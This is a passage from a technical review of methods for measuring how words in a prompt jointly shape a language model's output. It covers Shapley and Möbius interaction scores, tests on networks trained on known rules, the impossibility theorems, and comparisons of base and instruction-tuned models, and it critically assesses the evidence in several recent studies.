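Suppose the coefficients have their usual values of −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and +5 for the pair, and "impress" adds 1 regardless of the other words. The Shapley values are then 1.5 for "never", 0.5 for "fails" and 1 for "impress". The table shows which words each list would keep, with the true v in brackets.

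| Words kept | Best set, exact interactions | Worst set, exact interactions | Best set, Shapley values | Worst set, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | impress (1) | fails (−2) | never (−1) | fails (−2) |
| Two | never, fails (2) | fails, impress (−1) | never, impress (0) | fails, impress (−1) |

The exact interactions score 3 + 3 = 6, and the Shapley values score 1 + 1 = 2. The best single word is "impress", but the best pair doesn't include it. A ranking of single tokens can't select such a pair, because its best pair always contains its best token. With longer inputs nobody can check every set, so Baniecki and colleagues build the sets with a greedy search. The result therefore depends on the search as well as the scores.

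Baniecki and colleagues' experiments also show that a method can do well on one test and badly on another. XCLIP, another method, scores only the interactions between words and parts of the image. In pictures that combine four objects, it connected words to the right objects best, scoring 0.92, compared with 0.81 to 0.86 for versions of their own method and 0.37 for Shapley values. But it did badly on insertion and deletion. They think this is because it leaves out single-token effects and interactions within the caption or within the image.

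Tests that remove tokens one at a time can mislead when the prompt repeats information. Suppose a prompt states the same fact twice, in A and B. Either copy adds 4 to v, having both adds no more, and an unrelated token C adds 1. Shapley values correctly rank A and B (2 each) above C (1). But removing A alone changes nothing, while removing C lowers v by 1, so a test that stops after one deletion gives a better score to a method that ranks C first. After two deletions the result reverses, because removing A and B lowers v by 4, while removing C and A lowers it by only 1.

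Comparing methods fairly is also harder with pairs and longer phrases, because the top five phrases usually contain more tokens than the top five single tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts the distinct tokens in the top phrases for each input and makes the other methods remove the same number. It also includes a baseline that removes tokens at random. This baseline matters because in *ICE* (2026), which tested single-token scores on language models, 18 of 56 English configurations that used deletion were "anti-faithful" compared with random choices. Changing how the tokens were removed shifted results by up to 44 percentage points.

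A method that passes a deletion test has found tokens that matter as a set, at least when they are removed in the way the test removes them. SPEX did well on such a test even though, as Kang and colleagues point out, it isn't designed to find small influential sets. But a set of tokens can matter without any of them interacting, so the result doesn't confirm that the pairs SPEX lists interact.

### Networks trained on known rules

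A stronger test uses a model whose interactions we already know. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to tell valid strings of an artificial language from strings with one symbol changed. The networks classified every training and test string correctly, which they could do only by relying on the language's rules. A good interaction method should therefore give its highest scores to the symbols that a rule connects.

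In one language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" isn't. Only the first two symbols should interact. The other language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, and each bracket should interact most with its partner. Jumelet and Zuidema report results for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order, and say that transformers gave similar results.

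Jumelet and Zuidema compared seven methods. Three were the Shapley interaction index, the Shapley-Taylor index and integrated Hessians. Group ablation measures how much the output falls when both symbols are removed. Archipelago, in the version used here, measures how much the output rises when only those two are kept. The last two methods use second derivatives at the actual input and need no replacement symbols. For each symbol, they ranked its interactions with all the others and recorded the correct partner's rank. A score of 1 means the correct partner always ranked first, and random rankings give about 0.5.

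| Method | Identical symbols, zeros | Identical symbols, valid strings | Identical symbols, invalid strings | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 |

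The column headings show what replaced the removed symbols: vectors of zeros, symbols from other valid or invalid strings, or the other type of bracket. This choice mattered at least as much as the method. On the identical-symbols language, integrated Hessians went from perfect to worse than chance when the replacements came from invalid strings instead of valid ones, and Archipelago did the opposite. The plain second derivative reached 0.93 on that language but only 0.41 on brackets.

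Perfect accuracy doesn't prevent this, because it determines the network's output only for complete strings. Interactions also depend on the output when missing symbols are replaced with vectors of zeros, and training didn't determine what that output should be.

Swapping the bracket type works so well because it uses the rule that partners must match in type. Swapping the type of one bracket makes a valid string invalid, but swapping its partner too makes it valid again. If v is 1 for a valid string and 0 for an invalid one, the pairwise difference for partners is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For two brackets that aren't partners, swapping both leaves the string invalid, so the difference is 1. English has no equivalent swap. Drawing replacements that fit the symbols still present is a more general method and gave both Shapley indices 0.99 on brackets, but for ordinary text it requires another language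 model to suggest plausible words.

The rankings changed again on real sentences. Jumelet and Zuidema tested RoBERTa, an encoder fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and checked whether each word interacted most with the word it grammatically depends on. Zero-vector replacements, a poor choice for brackets, were now among the best, scoring 0.75 with the Shapley interaction index and 0.74 with Shapley-Taylor. Group ablation scored from 0.49 to 0.76 depending on the replacement. These lower scores could mean that the methods failed or that RoBERTa relies less on grammatical links than expected, and the test can't separate the two explanations. Success on a small model with known rules may not carry over to a large one, which Jumelet and Zuidema call the attribution generalisation problem.

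*How do features act in an individual prediction* (2026) separates these two explanations, though on numerical data instead of text. It uses eight artificial functions with known structure and runs each test twice. The first run applies the interaction methods to the function itself, so any error comes from the method. The second applies them to a random forest, boosted trees or a small neural network trained on noisy samples from the function. Extra errors in the second run may accurately describe interactions that are in the trained model but not in the original function.

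*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) starts from language models' real answers to prompts describing people with different attributes. It builds new datasets that keep the separate effects of each attribute but contain no interactions, then adds interactions of known size to some of them. Researchers can then count the added interactions a method misses and the false ones it reports, including on datasets with no interactions. Because the interactions are added to the answers and not to the model, the test checks the statistics but not whether masking words in a prompt reveals how the model combines them.

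### Agreement with linguistics

Researchers also compare interaction scores with what linguists know about language. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) calculated Shapley-Taylor scores for pairs of tokens in Wikipedia text, using BERT and the base model GPT-2. It calculated each interaction as a vector over the model's whole output and used the length of that vector as the score. The scores therefore have no sign and can't be used to tell synergy from redundancy.

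Interactions were weaker when the two tokens were further apart and when the pair was further from the word being predicted, so Singhvi and colleagues compared pairs only with others at the same distances. Their clearest result was that tokens in the same fixed phrase interacted more than average. This effect was stronger in phrases like "close call", whose meanings don't follow from their words, than in phrases like "near miss", whose words keep their usual meanings. Both kinds of phrase are common word combinations, so frequency alone can't easily explain the difference.

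The evidence on grammar is much weaker. Singhvi and colleagues counted how many grammatical links separate two words and correlated this count with the words' interaction. For GPT-2, the correlations in their chart run from −0.05 to −0.09, so even the largest accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks, though they describe the correlation as strong. The correlations for BERT were equally small and had mixed signs.

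An earlier version of the same study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), reported the opposite, finding a strong relationship with grammar in BERT but not in GPT-2. A previous abstract, *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, reported the same pattern. The 2024 version concluded that BERT's interactions are more hierarchical. The 2025 version explains the reversed result by citing other research in which models that predict the next word handle grammar more consistently. Both explanations sound reasonable, so a result that makes linguistic sense is little evidence that the scores are right.

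Interactions between pieces of the same word are also a weak test of a score, because opposite results both seem natural. In the 2024 version, these pieces interacted less than other pairs in BERT, supposedly because each piece is easy to predict from its context. In the Gemma 3 study, they had some of the strongest interactions, which also makes sense because masking one piece ruins the word.

In *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions* (2025), Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues draw stronger conclusions from less evidence. They asked five instruction-tuned models whether a second sentence, which contained a metaphor, followed from the first or contradicted it. Some prompts also included an explanation of the metaphor, its source domain (such as conflict) or its target domain (such as discussion). They calculated Shapley values and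 interactions for the two smallest models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, treating phrases as single units so that there were at most 12.

In one example, where the second sentence is "The faculty meeting was a war", both "a war" and the source domain "conflict/violence" had high Shapley values for Mistral. From this and one other example, Sengupta and colleagues suggest that the model reasons about metaphors in a way that parallels human interpretation. But a model that merely associates "war" with "violence" could produce the same scores. High Shapley values for two units also don't show that the units interact.

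The accuracy results are also less favourable than the paper suggests. It reports that the best version of the prompt included a source or target domain in seven of the ten combinations of model and setting (70%). But six of the eight versions included at least one of the two, so a version chosen at random would do so 75% of the time. Explanations lowered the F1 score of all three larger models, although the paper states that they helped in all settings. With ten worked examples in the prompt, for instance, adding explanations lowered Gemma 2 27B's score from 0.869 to 0.688.

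Human expectations are useful for spotting an obviously broken method, but they have the same limitation as the labelled pairs in the Gemma 3 study. If a model gets its answer through a shortcut, a method that always highlights sensible phrases would hide the shortcut.

### How errors grow with order

Noise in the outputs affects large interactions most, because the Möbius coefficient of k tokens combines 2^k outputs. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the variances add up whether we add or subtract the outputs. The variance of the coefficient is therefore 2^k × σ², and its standard deviation is

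σ × 2^(k/2)

The error in the interaction score is 4σ for four tokens and 32σ for ten, where σ is the standard deviation of a single output measurement. To reduce the error for ten tokens to σ, a researcher would have to measure each of the 1,024 outputs 1,024 times, which takes about a million runs.

Noise can also fill a list of the strongest interactions with false ones. A ten-word prompt has 252 sets of five words. Even if none of them interacted, normally distributed errors would give about 13 of these sets a coefficient larger than 11σ in magnitude. This is a serious problem when v comes from sampled responses or another model's judgement, but less so when v comes from log-probabilities read directly from the model, which vary little between runs.

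Averaging over contexts reduces the error. The Banzhaf interaction of a pair of words in a ten-word prompt uses all 1,024 outputs and has a standard deviation of only σ/8. But it measures the pair's average interaction across contexts, not the pair's interaction without the other words.

More runs don't reduce errors caused by unnatural prompts, because these errors are the same in every run. The output for the fully masked prompt, v(none), appears in every Möbius coefficient. If it is 1 too high, every coefficient for an even number of tokens is 1 too high and every coefficient for an odd number is 1 too low. The full set of coefficients still reproduces all the recorded outputs exactly, so a reconstruction test can't detect the error.

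### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some questions, Shapley values and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing. The result depends on five premises:

1. The scores are complete. They add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline.
2. The scores are linear. If the model is a sum of functions that each use one input, an input's score depends only on its own function.
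3. The input can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof also works for inputs with more than a few distinct values.
4. The model could be any function from a rich class, one that allows any behaviour within the range and straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
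5. The user sees only the scores and wants to know how the output changes within the range, for example whether it rises or falls as the input increases.

Under these premises, no rule for interpreting the scores beats a coin flip in the worst case. When a rule is used to distinguish two possible behaviours, its rates of correct answers for each behaviour add up to at most 100%, a total a user could also reach by ignoring the scores.

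If a model f has only one input, completeness makes that input's score f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline, regardless of how f behaves between x′ and x. Suppose two models both output 2 at x′ = 0 and 5 at x = 1, but at x the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling. The input's score is 3 in both models, so the score doesn't show whether increasing the input would raise the output.

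The theorem is about the worst case, so ordinary models could be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all tests. Simpler local methods, including gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. The tests didn't include language models.

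The theorem doesn't cover questions about masked prompts. Each token in these prompts is either present or masked, so premise 3 fails. A full list of Möbius coefficients also determines v for every coalition. But a list that covers only single tokens and pairs leaves some outputs undetermined because it omits larger groups, as Bordt and von Luxburg showed.

The theorem's reasoning probably does apply to questions about changing a token, such as what would happen if "never" became "rarely", because the token has thousands of possible values. Adding interaction scores wouldn't help. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of inputs, and their proof uses models that are sums of single-input functions and so have no interactions. An index such as Shapley-Taylor would correctly give every pair a score of zero, and two models that behave differently would still have identical lists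 of scores. The theorem therefore limits what we can infer from interaction scores about reworded prompts, but it doesn't show that the scores fail to detect interactions.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof requires that equally good models can rank the inputs differently, so it matters less when explaining one fixed model. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-input scores fail even for very simple functions that contain one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for scores for whole groups, which supports scoring the phrase "never fails" as a unit.

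Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering a specific question about a model by running it many times on the relevant inputs. In their example, checking whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs. A researcher needs only four runs to calculate how two tokens interact when the rest of the prompt is in place. Testing another way of removing the tokens takes three more, because the run on the full prompt can be reused. To find out what happens if "never" becomes "rarely", the researcher can make that change and run the model again.

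## Base models compared with instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning changes how a model responds to a prompt, so it may also change which words of the prompt jointly shape its response. The Gemma 3 study found a difference between base and tuned models, but some of its base models did not respond to the prompts as intended. Multiple-choice questions allow a fairer comparison, because even a base model assigns a probability to the correct answer.

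### How much interactions change with the prompt's format

Qin and colleagues compared 50 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from ARC, a set of science questions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They put each question into five templates that differed only in format. For example, "Answers:" became "ANSWERS:", a colon became a double colon, or "A." became "A)". For each template, they masked every combination of question and option words and calculated the AND and OR interactions for the log-odds of the correct answer. If formatting doesn't affect a model, these interactions should barely change between templates.

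Before comparing two templates, they rescale each set of interactions so that the strongest has size 1 and the weakest has size 0. They keep the interactions whose size exceeds 0.1 under at least one of the two templates. If an interaction is a under one template and b under the other, its relative change is

|a − b| / [(|a| + |b|) / 2]

The sensitivity score averages this change over all kept interactions, template pairs and questions. It ranges from 0, when nothing changes, to 2. An interaction that doubles contributes 0.67, and one that changes sign or vanishes contributes 2, however small it was. In the earlier question about which animal doesn't lay eggs, the small change in the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" contributes about 0.03 if we ignore the rescaling. The four-word interaction that included "NOT" and "dogs" changed sign, so it contributes 2.

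On ARC, the scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for the base model Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even the lowest score is high, because if no interaction changed sign, it would mean that a typical interaction was about 4.5 times as strong under one template as under the other.

The tuned model was steadier than its base version in 14 of 15 pairs. The table shows seven of the 15 pairs, including the ones with the largest fall and the only rise.

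| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 1.578 | 1.368 | −0.210 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.655 | 1.473 | −0.182 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1.752 | 1.631 | −0.121 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.507 | 1.433 | −0.074 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.555 | 1.499 | −0.056 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.716 | 1.691 | −0.025 |
| OLMoE 7B | 1.711 | 1.723 | +0.012 |

The score fell by an average of 0.087, or about 5%, across all 15 pairs. Model size made a bigger difference. Among the tuned Qwen2.5 models, the score fell from 1.684 at 0.5 billion parameters to 1.268 at 72 billion. Adding a worked example to the prompt also lowered the score.

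The largest fall in the table, for Qwen2 7B, may be partly an artefact. The researchers masked words with one filler token in the base model and a different one in the tuned version, so the two scores don't measure quite the same thing. The researchers attribute the improvement to supervised fine-tuning (training on example responses), but developers had also trained some of the chat models on human preferences, and comparing finished models can't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

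Qin and colleagues then grouped the interactions by order. Low-order interactions, which involve up to a third of the words, were the most stable, and tuning stabilized them the most. Tuning had little effect on the stability of interactions among more than two thirds of the words. The low-order category is broad enough to include the unstable four-word interaction in the question about eggs, which has 13 words.

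When changing the template changed the model's answer, about half of the strong interactions changed sign, as we would expect if the signs under the two templates were unrelated. Only 3% to 7% kept their sign and stayed within a factor of two of their original size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most strong interactions were unstable (60% to 80% in the individual questions the paper examines).

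### An unstable model or an unstable measure

Qin and colleagues conclude that a model can reach the same answer through very different combinations of words, and that tests of its final answers miss this instability. But the score could also be high for a model that hardly reacts to formatting.

The metric measures relative change and gives every interaction equal weight. An interaction that falls from 0.11 to 0.01 contributes 1.67, even if the strongest interactions stay the same.

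Errors also grow with the order of the interaction. If a new template shifted the output on each masked prompt by even a small random amount, high-order interactions would look unstable in any model, and tuning could do little to change that. Even rounding may matter. Qin and colleagues ran the models with 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.016 apart between 16 and 32, a plausible range for logits. The interaction among all 13 words of the question about eggs combines 8,192 outputs, so independent rounding errors at this spacing would add up to about 0.4.

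The AND and OR weights aren't unique either. The redundant pair with outputs 0, 3, 3 and 4 had two lists of rules with the same total weight, one with only OR rules and one with both kinds. If the fitting procedure returned the first list for one template and the second for the other, the sensitivity score would be 1.5 even if the model's outputs were identical. The procedure always starts from the same even split, so identical outputs should give identical lists, but small differences in the outputs could still change the list.

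However, models with lower scores were more likely to give the same answer under different templates, which wouldn't be expected if the score measured only noise. The ranking of the 50 models also barely depended on the 0.1 cut-off, with an average rank correlation of 0.99 between cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.20.

In the published scores, the average fall from base to tuned models grows with the cut-off, from 0.06 at a cut-off of 0.05 to 0.09 at 0.10 and 0.10 at 0.15. This suggests that tuning mainly steadies the stronger interactions, while the weaker ones add noise. However, tuning may instead make the words of the question matter more. If their effects doubled while the shifts caused by formatting stayed the same size, the score would fall even though formatting affected the outputs as much as before.

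The difference between base and tuned models is probably real, but the finding that most interactions are unstable is much less certain. Running the same template twice with slightly different numerical precision would be a useful check. The resulting score would measure how much apparent instability arises when the prompt hasn't changed.

The researchers also compared the vectors in each model's final layer across templates. By one measure of similarity, the tuned model's vectors varied less than the base model's in 7 of the 15 pairs, and by another measure in 9. The researchers conclude that such measures are too coarse, partly because their results don't match the interaction scores, though this is a good reason only if the interaction scores are right.

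### Prompt sensitivity in whole responses

Tuning has more mixed effects in studies of whole responses. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) varied prompts without changing their intent and let the model respond to each version. Its index measures how much the log-probability of a response changes, per token, when one version of the prompt replaces another. The tuned model was steadier in three of four pairs of base and tuned models when the templates of MMLU questions varied, but less steady in all four when open-ended requests were paraphrased. For example, tuning raised the index for Llama 2 7B from 0.25 to 0.66 on the paraphrased requests.

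*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) used the same index on models tuned for the study. Conventional instruction tuning often made a model more prompt-sensitive than its base version, as it did for Llama 3 8B on every training dataset. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that standard instruction tuning raises average performance but does little to reduce prompt sensitivity.

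Qin and colleagues also tested paraphrased open-ended requests and still found tuned models steadier. POSIX and the interaction score can disagree because only the interaction score is rescaled. If tuning made a model more confident by doubling all its log-odds, every interaction would double too, but the rescaling would leave the interaction score unchanged, while POSIX would usually rise. A tuned model that strongly prefers one exact wording can therefore look sensitive on POSIX while its interactions keep the same relative strengths.

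Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, and measured how much their performance varied across paraphrased instructions before and after training. The variation fell by 54% to 71% for the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but did not change reliably for the 8-billion-parameter model. In a second task about products, the 8-billion-parameter model appeared to vary more across instructions after training when it generated its answer freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Its average accuracy was similar with either scoring method, so the choice of method alone can change the conclusion.

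### Fine-tuning models that already follow instructions

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* measured interactions for the first token of the response repeatedly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and classed them as removed, preserved or new. Removed interactions were above a cut-off before training but have since dropped below it. Preserved interactions were above the cut-off at every check so far. All other interactions currently above it count as new. This includes any interaction that dropped below the cut-off once and then returned, which could inflate the new group over a long training run.

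Most of the removed interactions disappeared within about the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions were mostly high-order (involving many words), and their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled out. Almost none of them appeared in a second model fine-tuned on the same data. The preserved interactions were few and mostly low-order, and in most cases over half of their total strength came from interactions that the second model shared. Later in training, many new high-order interactions appeared that again largely cancelled out, while the gap between the training and test losses widened. The paper describes the early phase as removing noise and the later one as overfitting, and recommends using interactions to decide when to stop training.

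The early phase is short compared with the whole run, but its 1,000 steps used 64,000 examples, at 64 per step. That is more than one pass through the largest named dataset, about 58,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion, and more than four passes through Dolly, a set of about 15,000 requests and responses. The result therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that a small number of examples is enough. The full run made 30 passes through the data, so the models' eventual overfitting isn't surprising.

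Measurement error would also produce high-order interactions that cancel out and don't appear in other models. A constant level of error wouldn't explain why these interactions disappear early in training and return later, so the models probably did change. But one test of this adds little evidence. It uses each group of interactions alone to predict the first token of the response, and the preserved interactions predict it better than the removed ones. If the effects in a group cancel out, they add up to log-odds of about zero, which gives every token a probability of about 50%, so the removed interactions were bound to predict badly.

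The main problem with using this study to compare base and tuned models is that all the models listed already followed instructions before the experiment: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it. The study therefore describes what further training on a particular dataset does to such models. It can't show which interactions appeared or disappeared when developers first instruction-tuned the base models. Repeating the experiment from the base version of Llama 3 8B would be a more direct test.

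### Persona and task at one site in the network

Another approach is to examine the vectors inside a network. At each token position, a transformer has a vector that every layer reads and adds to. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested whether the effects of a persona and a task simply add up in this vector. The prompts combined personas such as Warren Buffett with tasks such as recommending a book. Xu also used a neutral persona, "a thoughtful person", and a neutral task, giving advice about a difficult decision. Each combination then gives four prompts, and the interaction at a particular layer and position is

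h(both) − h(persona only) − h(task only) + h(neither)

where h is the vector. This is the pairwise difference applied to vectors instead of values of v. If it is zero, h(both) equals h(persona only) + h(task only) − h(neither). Xu replaced the real vector with this sum and measured how much the model's predictions for the next ten tokens changed, using KL divergence.

When Xu replaced the vector at the last prompt position in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, the median divergence was 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.03 at layer 10, 0.37 at layer 14 and 1.37 at layer 18. Xu treats values below 0.1 as essentially no change, so the sum works well at layers 6 and 10 but badly at layers 14 and 18. Divergence in the early layers was also low in two small instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and in a larger test with 48 combinations of longer personas and tasks.

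However, a small change in the output doesn't mean that the vectors add up. At layer 14 in Gemma, the cosine similarity between the combined effect and the sum of the separate effects was 0.874. At that angle, the interaction, which is the difference between the two vectors, must have at least √(1 − 0.874²), or 49%, of the combined effect's length. Xu suggests that the next layer's normalisation, which rescales the vector, may remove part of the difference, but did not test this.

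The model can also recover from a wrong vector because it can still draw on the persona in the prompt. Xu checked whether responses contained words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for a software engineer. They did in 16 of 24 cases without any intervention, 14 when Xu used the sum at layer 14, and 15 when Xu subtracted the persona's effect at that layer, but only 1 when the prompt contained no persona. Because subtracting the persona's effect barely changed the count, this test can't confirm that the sum represents the persona correctly.

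The vector also cannot replace the persona text. With the neutral persona, the model's predictions had a median divergence of 3.05 from its predictions with the long persona. Inserting the sum lowered this to 2.84, and even the real vector lowered it only to 2.64. Most of the persona's influence on a longer response must therefore reach the model in other ways, probably through attention to the persona's own tokens.

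### Instruction vectors across layers

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They compared the base version with one trained by supervised fine-tuning and one trained with DPO, a method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Their tasks included pairs with the same query but different instructions, such as stating an animal's colour or whether it can fly. The experiment works as follows:

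1. Run the model on an instruction and a query, and save the vectors at the last token of the instruction.
2. Run it again on a filler token and the query, without the instruction.
3. Replace the filler's vector at one or two layers with the saved ones, and measure how far the correct answer rises in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

Replacing the vector at two layers often helped more than the two single replacements added together, which Bigoulaeva and colleagues call superadditivity. For the question about flying, layers 3 and 7 were one of the best combinations, though replacing the vector at either layer alone helped much less.

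The main measure, reciprocal rank, makes superadditivity easier to find. It is 1 if the correct token is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Suppose the correct token is ranked tenth, and raising its logit by 2 moves it to fourth while raising it by 4 moves it to first. Two replacements that each add 2 to the logit would raise the reciprocal rank by 0.15 each separately and by 0.9 together, even though their effects on the logit are additive. Bigoulaeva and colleagues report the same pattern for the logits themselves, which is better evidence. But they tested significance on the ten best combinations for each task, and this selection favours superadditive results.

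They also wrote 200 versions of each instruction and trained a linear classifier to identify the task from the saved vectors. The classifier was more than 98% accurate, so the tasks are linearly separable. Linear separability describes how the vectors store information, not what later layers do with it, so it is compatible with superadditivity. For example, a linear classifier can read x from one vector and y from another. But if a later step multiplies x and y, changing only one of them from 0 to 1 leaves the product at 0, while changing both raises it to 1.

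According to Bigoulaeva and colleagues, the base model already forms vectors that represent the task, and instruction tuning enables those vectors to select which later pathways process the query. This is the most specific account here of what tuning changes, but the evidence is limited to tracing pathways in the 1-billion-parameter models by following only the position each attention head attends to most. One main finding, that the last instruction token usually starts the most pathways to the answer, held across the versions of the model, so it doesn't distinguish base from tuned models.

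### Why neither result measures token interactions

Xu's near-additivity is compatible with the superadditivity in OLMo-2 because the experiments differed. Xu combined two different parts of a prompt in one vector, at one layer, and left the prompt text in place. Bigoulaeva and colleagues removed the instruction, then combined vectors for it from two layers.

Two parts of a prompt can also interact in the output even if their effects add up inside the network. Suppose a persona and a task each add 1 to some coordinate of a vector, and the next layer subtracts 1 and sets any negative result to zero. The output is 0 with neither, 0 with either one alone and 1 with both. Their effects on the vector are additive, but their interaction in the output is 1. Superadditivity between layers doesn't imply an interaction between tokens either, since even a one-word instruction has a vector at every layer.

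A researcher could also use Xu's four prompts to measure the interaction in the output, by scoring the same response after each prompt and applying the pairwise formula to the response's log-probabilities. The neutral persona and task would replace masked text. Doing this for a base model and its tuned version would directly test whether tuning changes how the two phrases act together.

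## What interaction scores show about reasoning

Lou and colleagues call interactions the "primitive inference patterns" of a language model, meaning the basic units from which it builds a prediction. Li and Zhang had earlier described each interaction as a symbolic concept that the network encodes. On this view, the coefficients of −1 for "never", −2 for "fails" and +5 for the pair describe the steps by which the model judges the review, as well as how its output changes under masking. The argument runs as follows:

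1. Interactions reproduce the model's output on every masked version of the prompt.
2. Only a few interactions are large.
3. Different models have many of the same interactions.
4. Therefore, models reason with these interactions.

### Matching and sparsity

Interactions can reproduce even random outputs, so matching every masked output is not by itself evidence that the network uses them. Zhang's group largely accepts this. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) acknowledges that a good match between a network and a simpler model doesn't guarantee that they use the same inference patterns. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* calls matching "not the ultimate guarantee" that interactions are faithful. The case for interactions therefore depends on there being few of them and on finding the same ones elsewhere.

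Lou and colleagues cite a theorem that a network has few large interactions if it meets three conditions. No interaction may involve more than a certain number of words, the average output must rise as more words become visible, and that average must not be too small when only a few words are visible. The limit on size alone rules out most interactions in a ten-word sentence, reducing the possible AND interactions from 1,023 to 175 if none may involve more than three words. The phrase "never fails" violates the second condition, because v is 0 with both words masked and averages −1.5 with one of them present. That example still has only three non-zero interactions, so a function can be sparse without meeting the conditions, but the theorem can't guarantee sparsity for sentences that contain negation.

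The experimental evidence for sparsity is better. Fitting random outputs for ten words exactly would take about 1,023 rules, but Lou and colleagues typically kept only 50 to 150.

However, there may be several short lists for the same outputs. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* tested this by fitting AND and OR interactions twice, from different starting points, to one BERT model and one film-review sentence. Among the 100 strongest interactions of each kind, the two lists overlapped by just 21%. The model, sentence and outputs were the same both times, so at most one list can be the set of patterns the model reasons with, and we can't use sparsity to determine which one, if either, is correct.

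The paper's solution is to fit several models together. For each set of words, the new penalty counts mainly the largest weight that any of the models gives it, so once one model has a strong interaction, adding it to the others increases the penalty only a little. Suppose two models both produce the redundant pair's outputs of 0, 3, 3 and 4, for which two lists had the same penalty. The new penalty is 4 if both models get the same list and 6 if they get different ones, so the fit gives them the same list.

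That removes an arbitrary difference between the models, but the penalty also favours shared interactions when the models' outputs differ. This partly explains why the paper reports more shared interactions with the new method than with separate fits, for example between two sizes of BERT. To find out whether models really have interactions in common, researchers need to fit each model separately and compare the lists.

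### Interactions shared across models

Lou and colleagues compared interactions across 16 open models in June 2026. The models included six versions of Qwen, three of LLaMA, Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B and the older encoders BERT and RoBERTa. The prompts were the beginnings of sentences, 20 from financial datasets and 20 from Wikipedia articles. For each pair of models, they chose a next token that both models ranked highly and masked ten words in every combination. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models' lists with the same sign.

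The number of shared interactions ranged from 2 to 22, and the number of non-shared ones from 58 to 78. These ranges would fit a list of 80 interactions per model, with 3% to 28% of them shared. The shared interactions tended to be stronger and involve fewer words. Most of them raised the score of the chosen token, while the positive and negative effects of the non-shared ones largely cancelled out.

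Lou and colleagues also estimated how much of each prediction came from interactions shared by two models. The share was 61% to 77% for pairs of more advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, and lower for pairs that included BERT, RoBERTa or Falcon-7B. Based on these results, they suggest that advanced models may be converging on a common set of inference patterns.

The percentages look high partly because Lou and colleagues calculate them after positive and negative effects have cancelled out. Suppose the shared interactions add 2 to the score, while the non-shared ones add 5 and subtract 4, for a net effect of 1. The shared interactions then account for 2 of the 3 points in the prediction, or 67%, but only 2 of the 11 points of total strength, or 18%. The cancellation also applies only to the full prompt. Masking a few words can remove some of the positive effects and leave the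 negative ones, which makes the non-shared interactions matter a great deal.

Chance can also explain part of the finding that shared interactions involve few words. Ten words form 45 pairs but 252 sets of five. If two models each had ten random pairs, they would share 2.2 on average, compared with 0.4 for ten random sets of five. The study also counts single-word effects as interactions of order one. With only ten words, two models can easily share some of these effects without combining any words in the same way.

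Choosing a token that both models rank highly also makes agreement more likely, because it selects predictions on which the models already agree. The study lacks a comparison between two fits of the same model. If two such fits can overlap by only 21%, a low overlap between two models might reflect the fitting procedure more than any difference between the models. Fitting each model several times would show how much overlap to expect when the model is unchanged.

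### Could shared training text explain the overlap?

Researchers calculate interactions entirely from outputs, so two models that give the same probabilities on every masked prompt have the same Möbius coefficients, whatever happens inside them. Better models predict ordinary text more accurately, so their outputs should become more alike. Their interactions should then overlap more, even if the models work in quite different ways.

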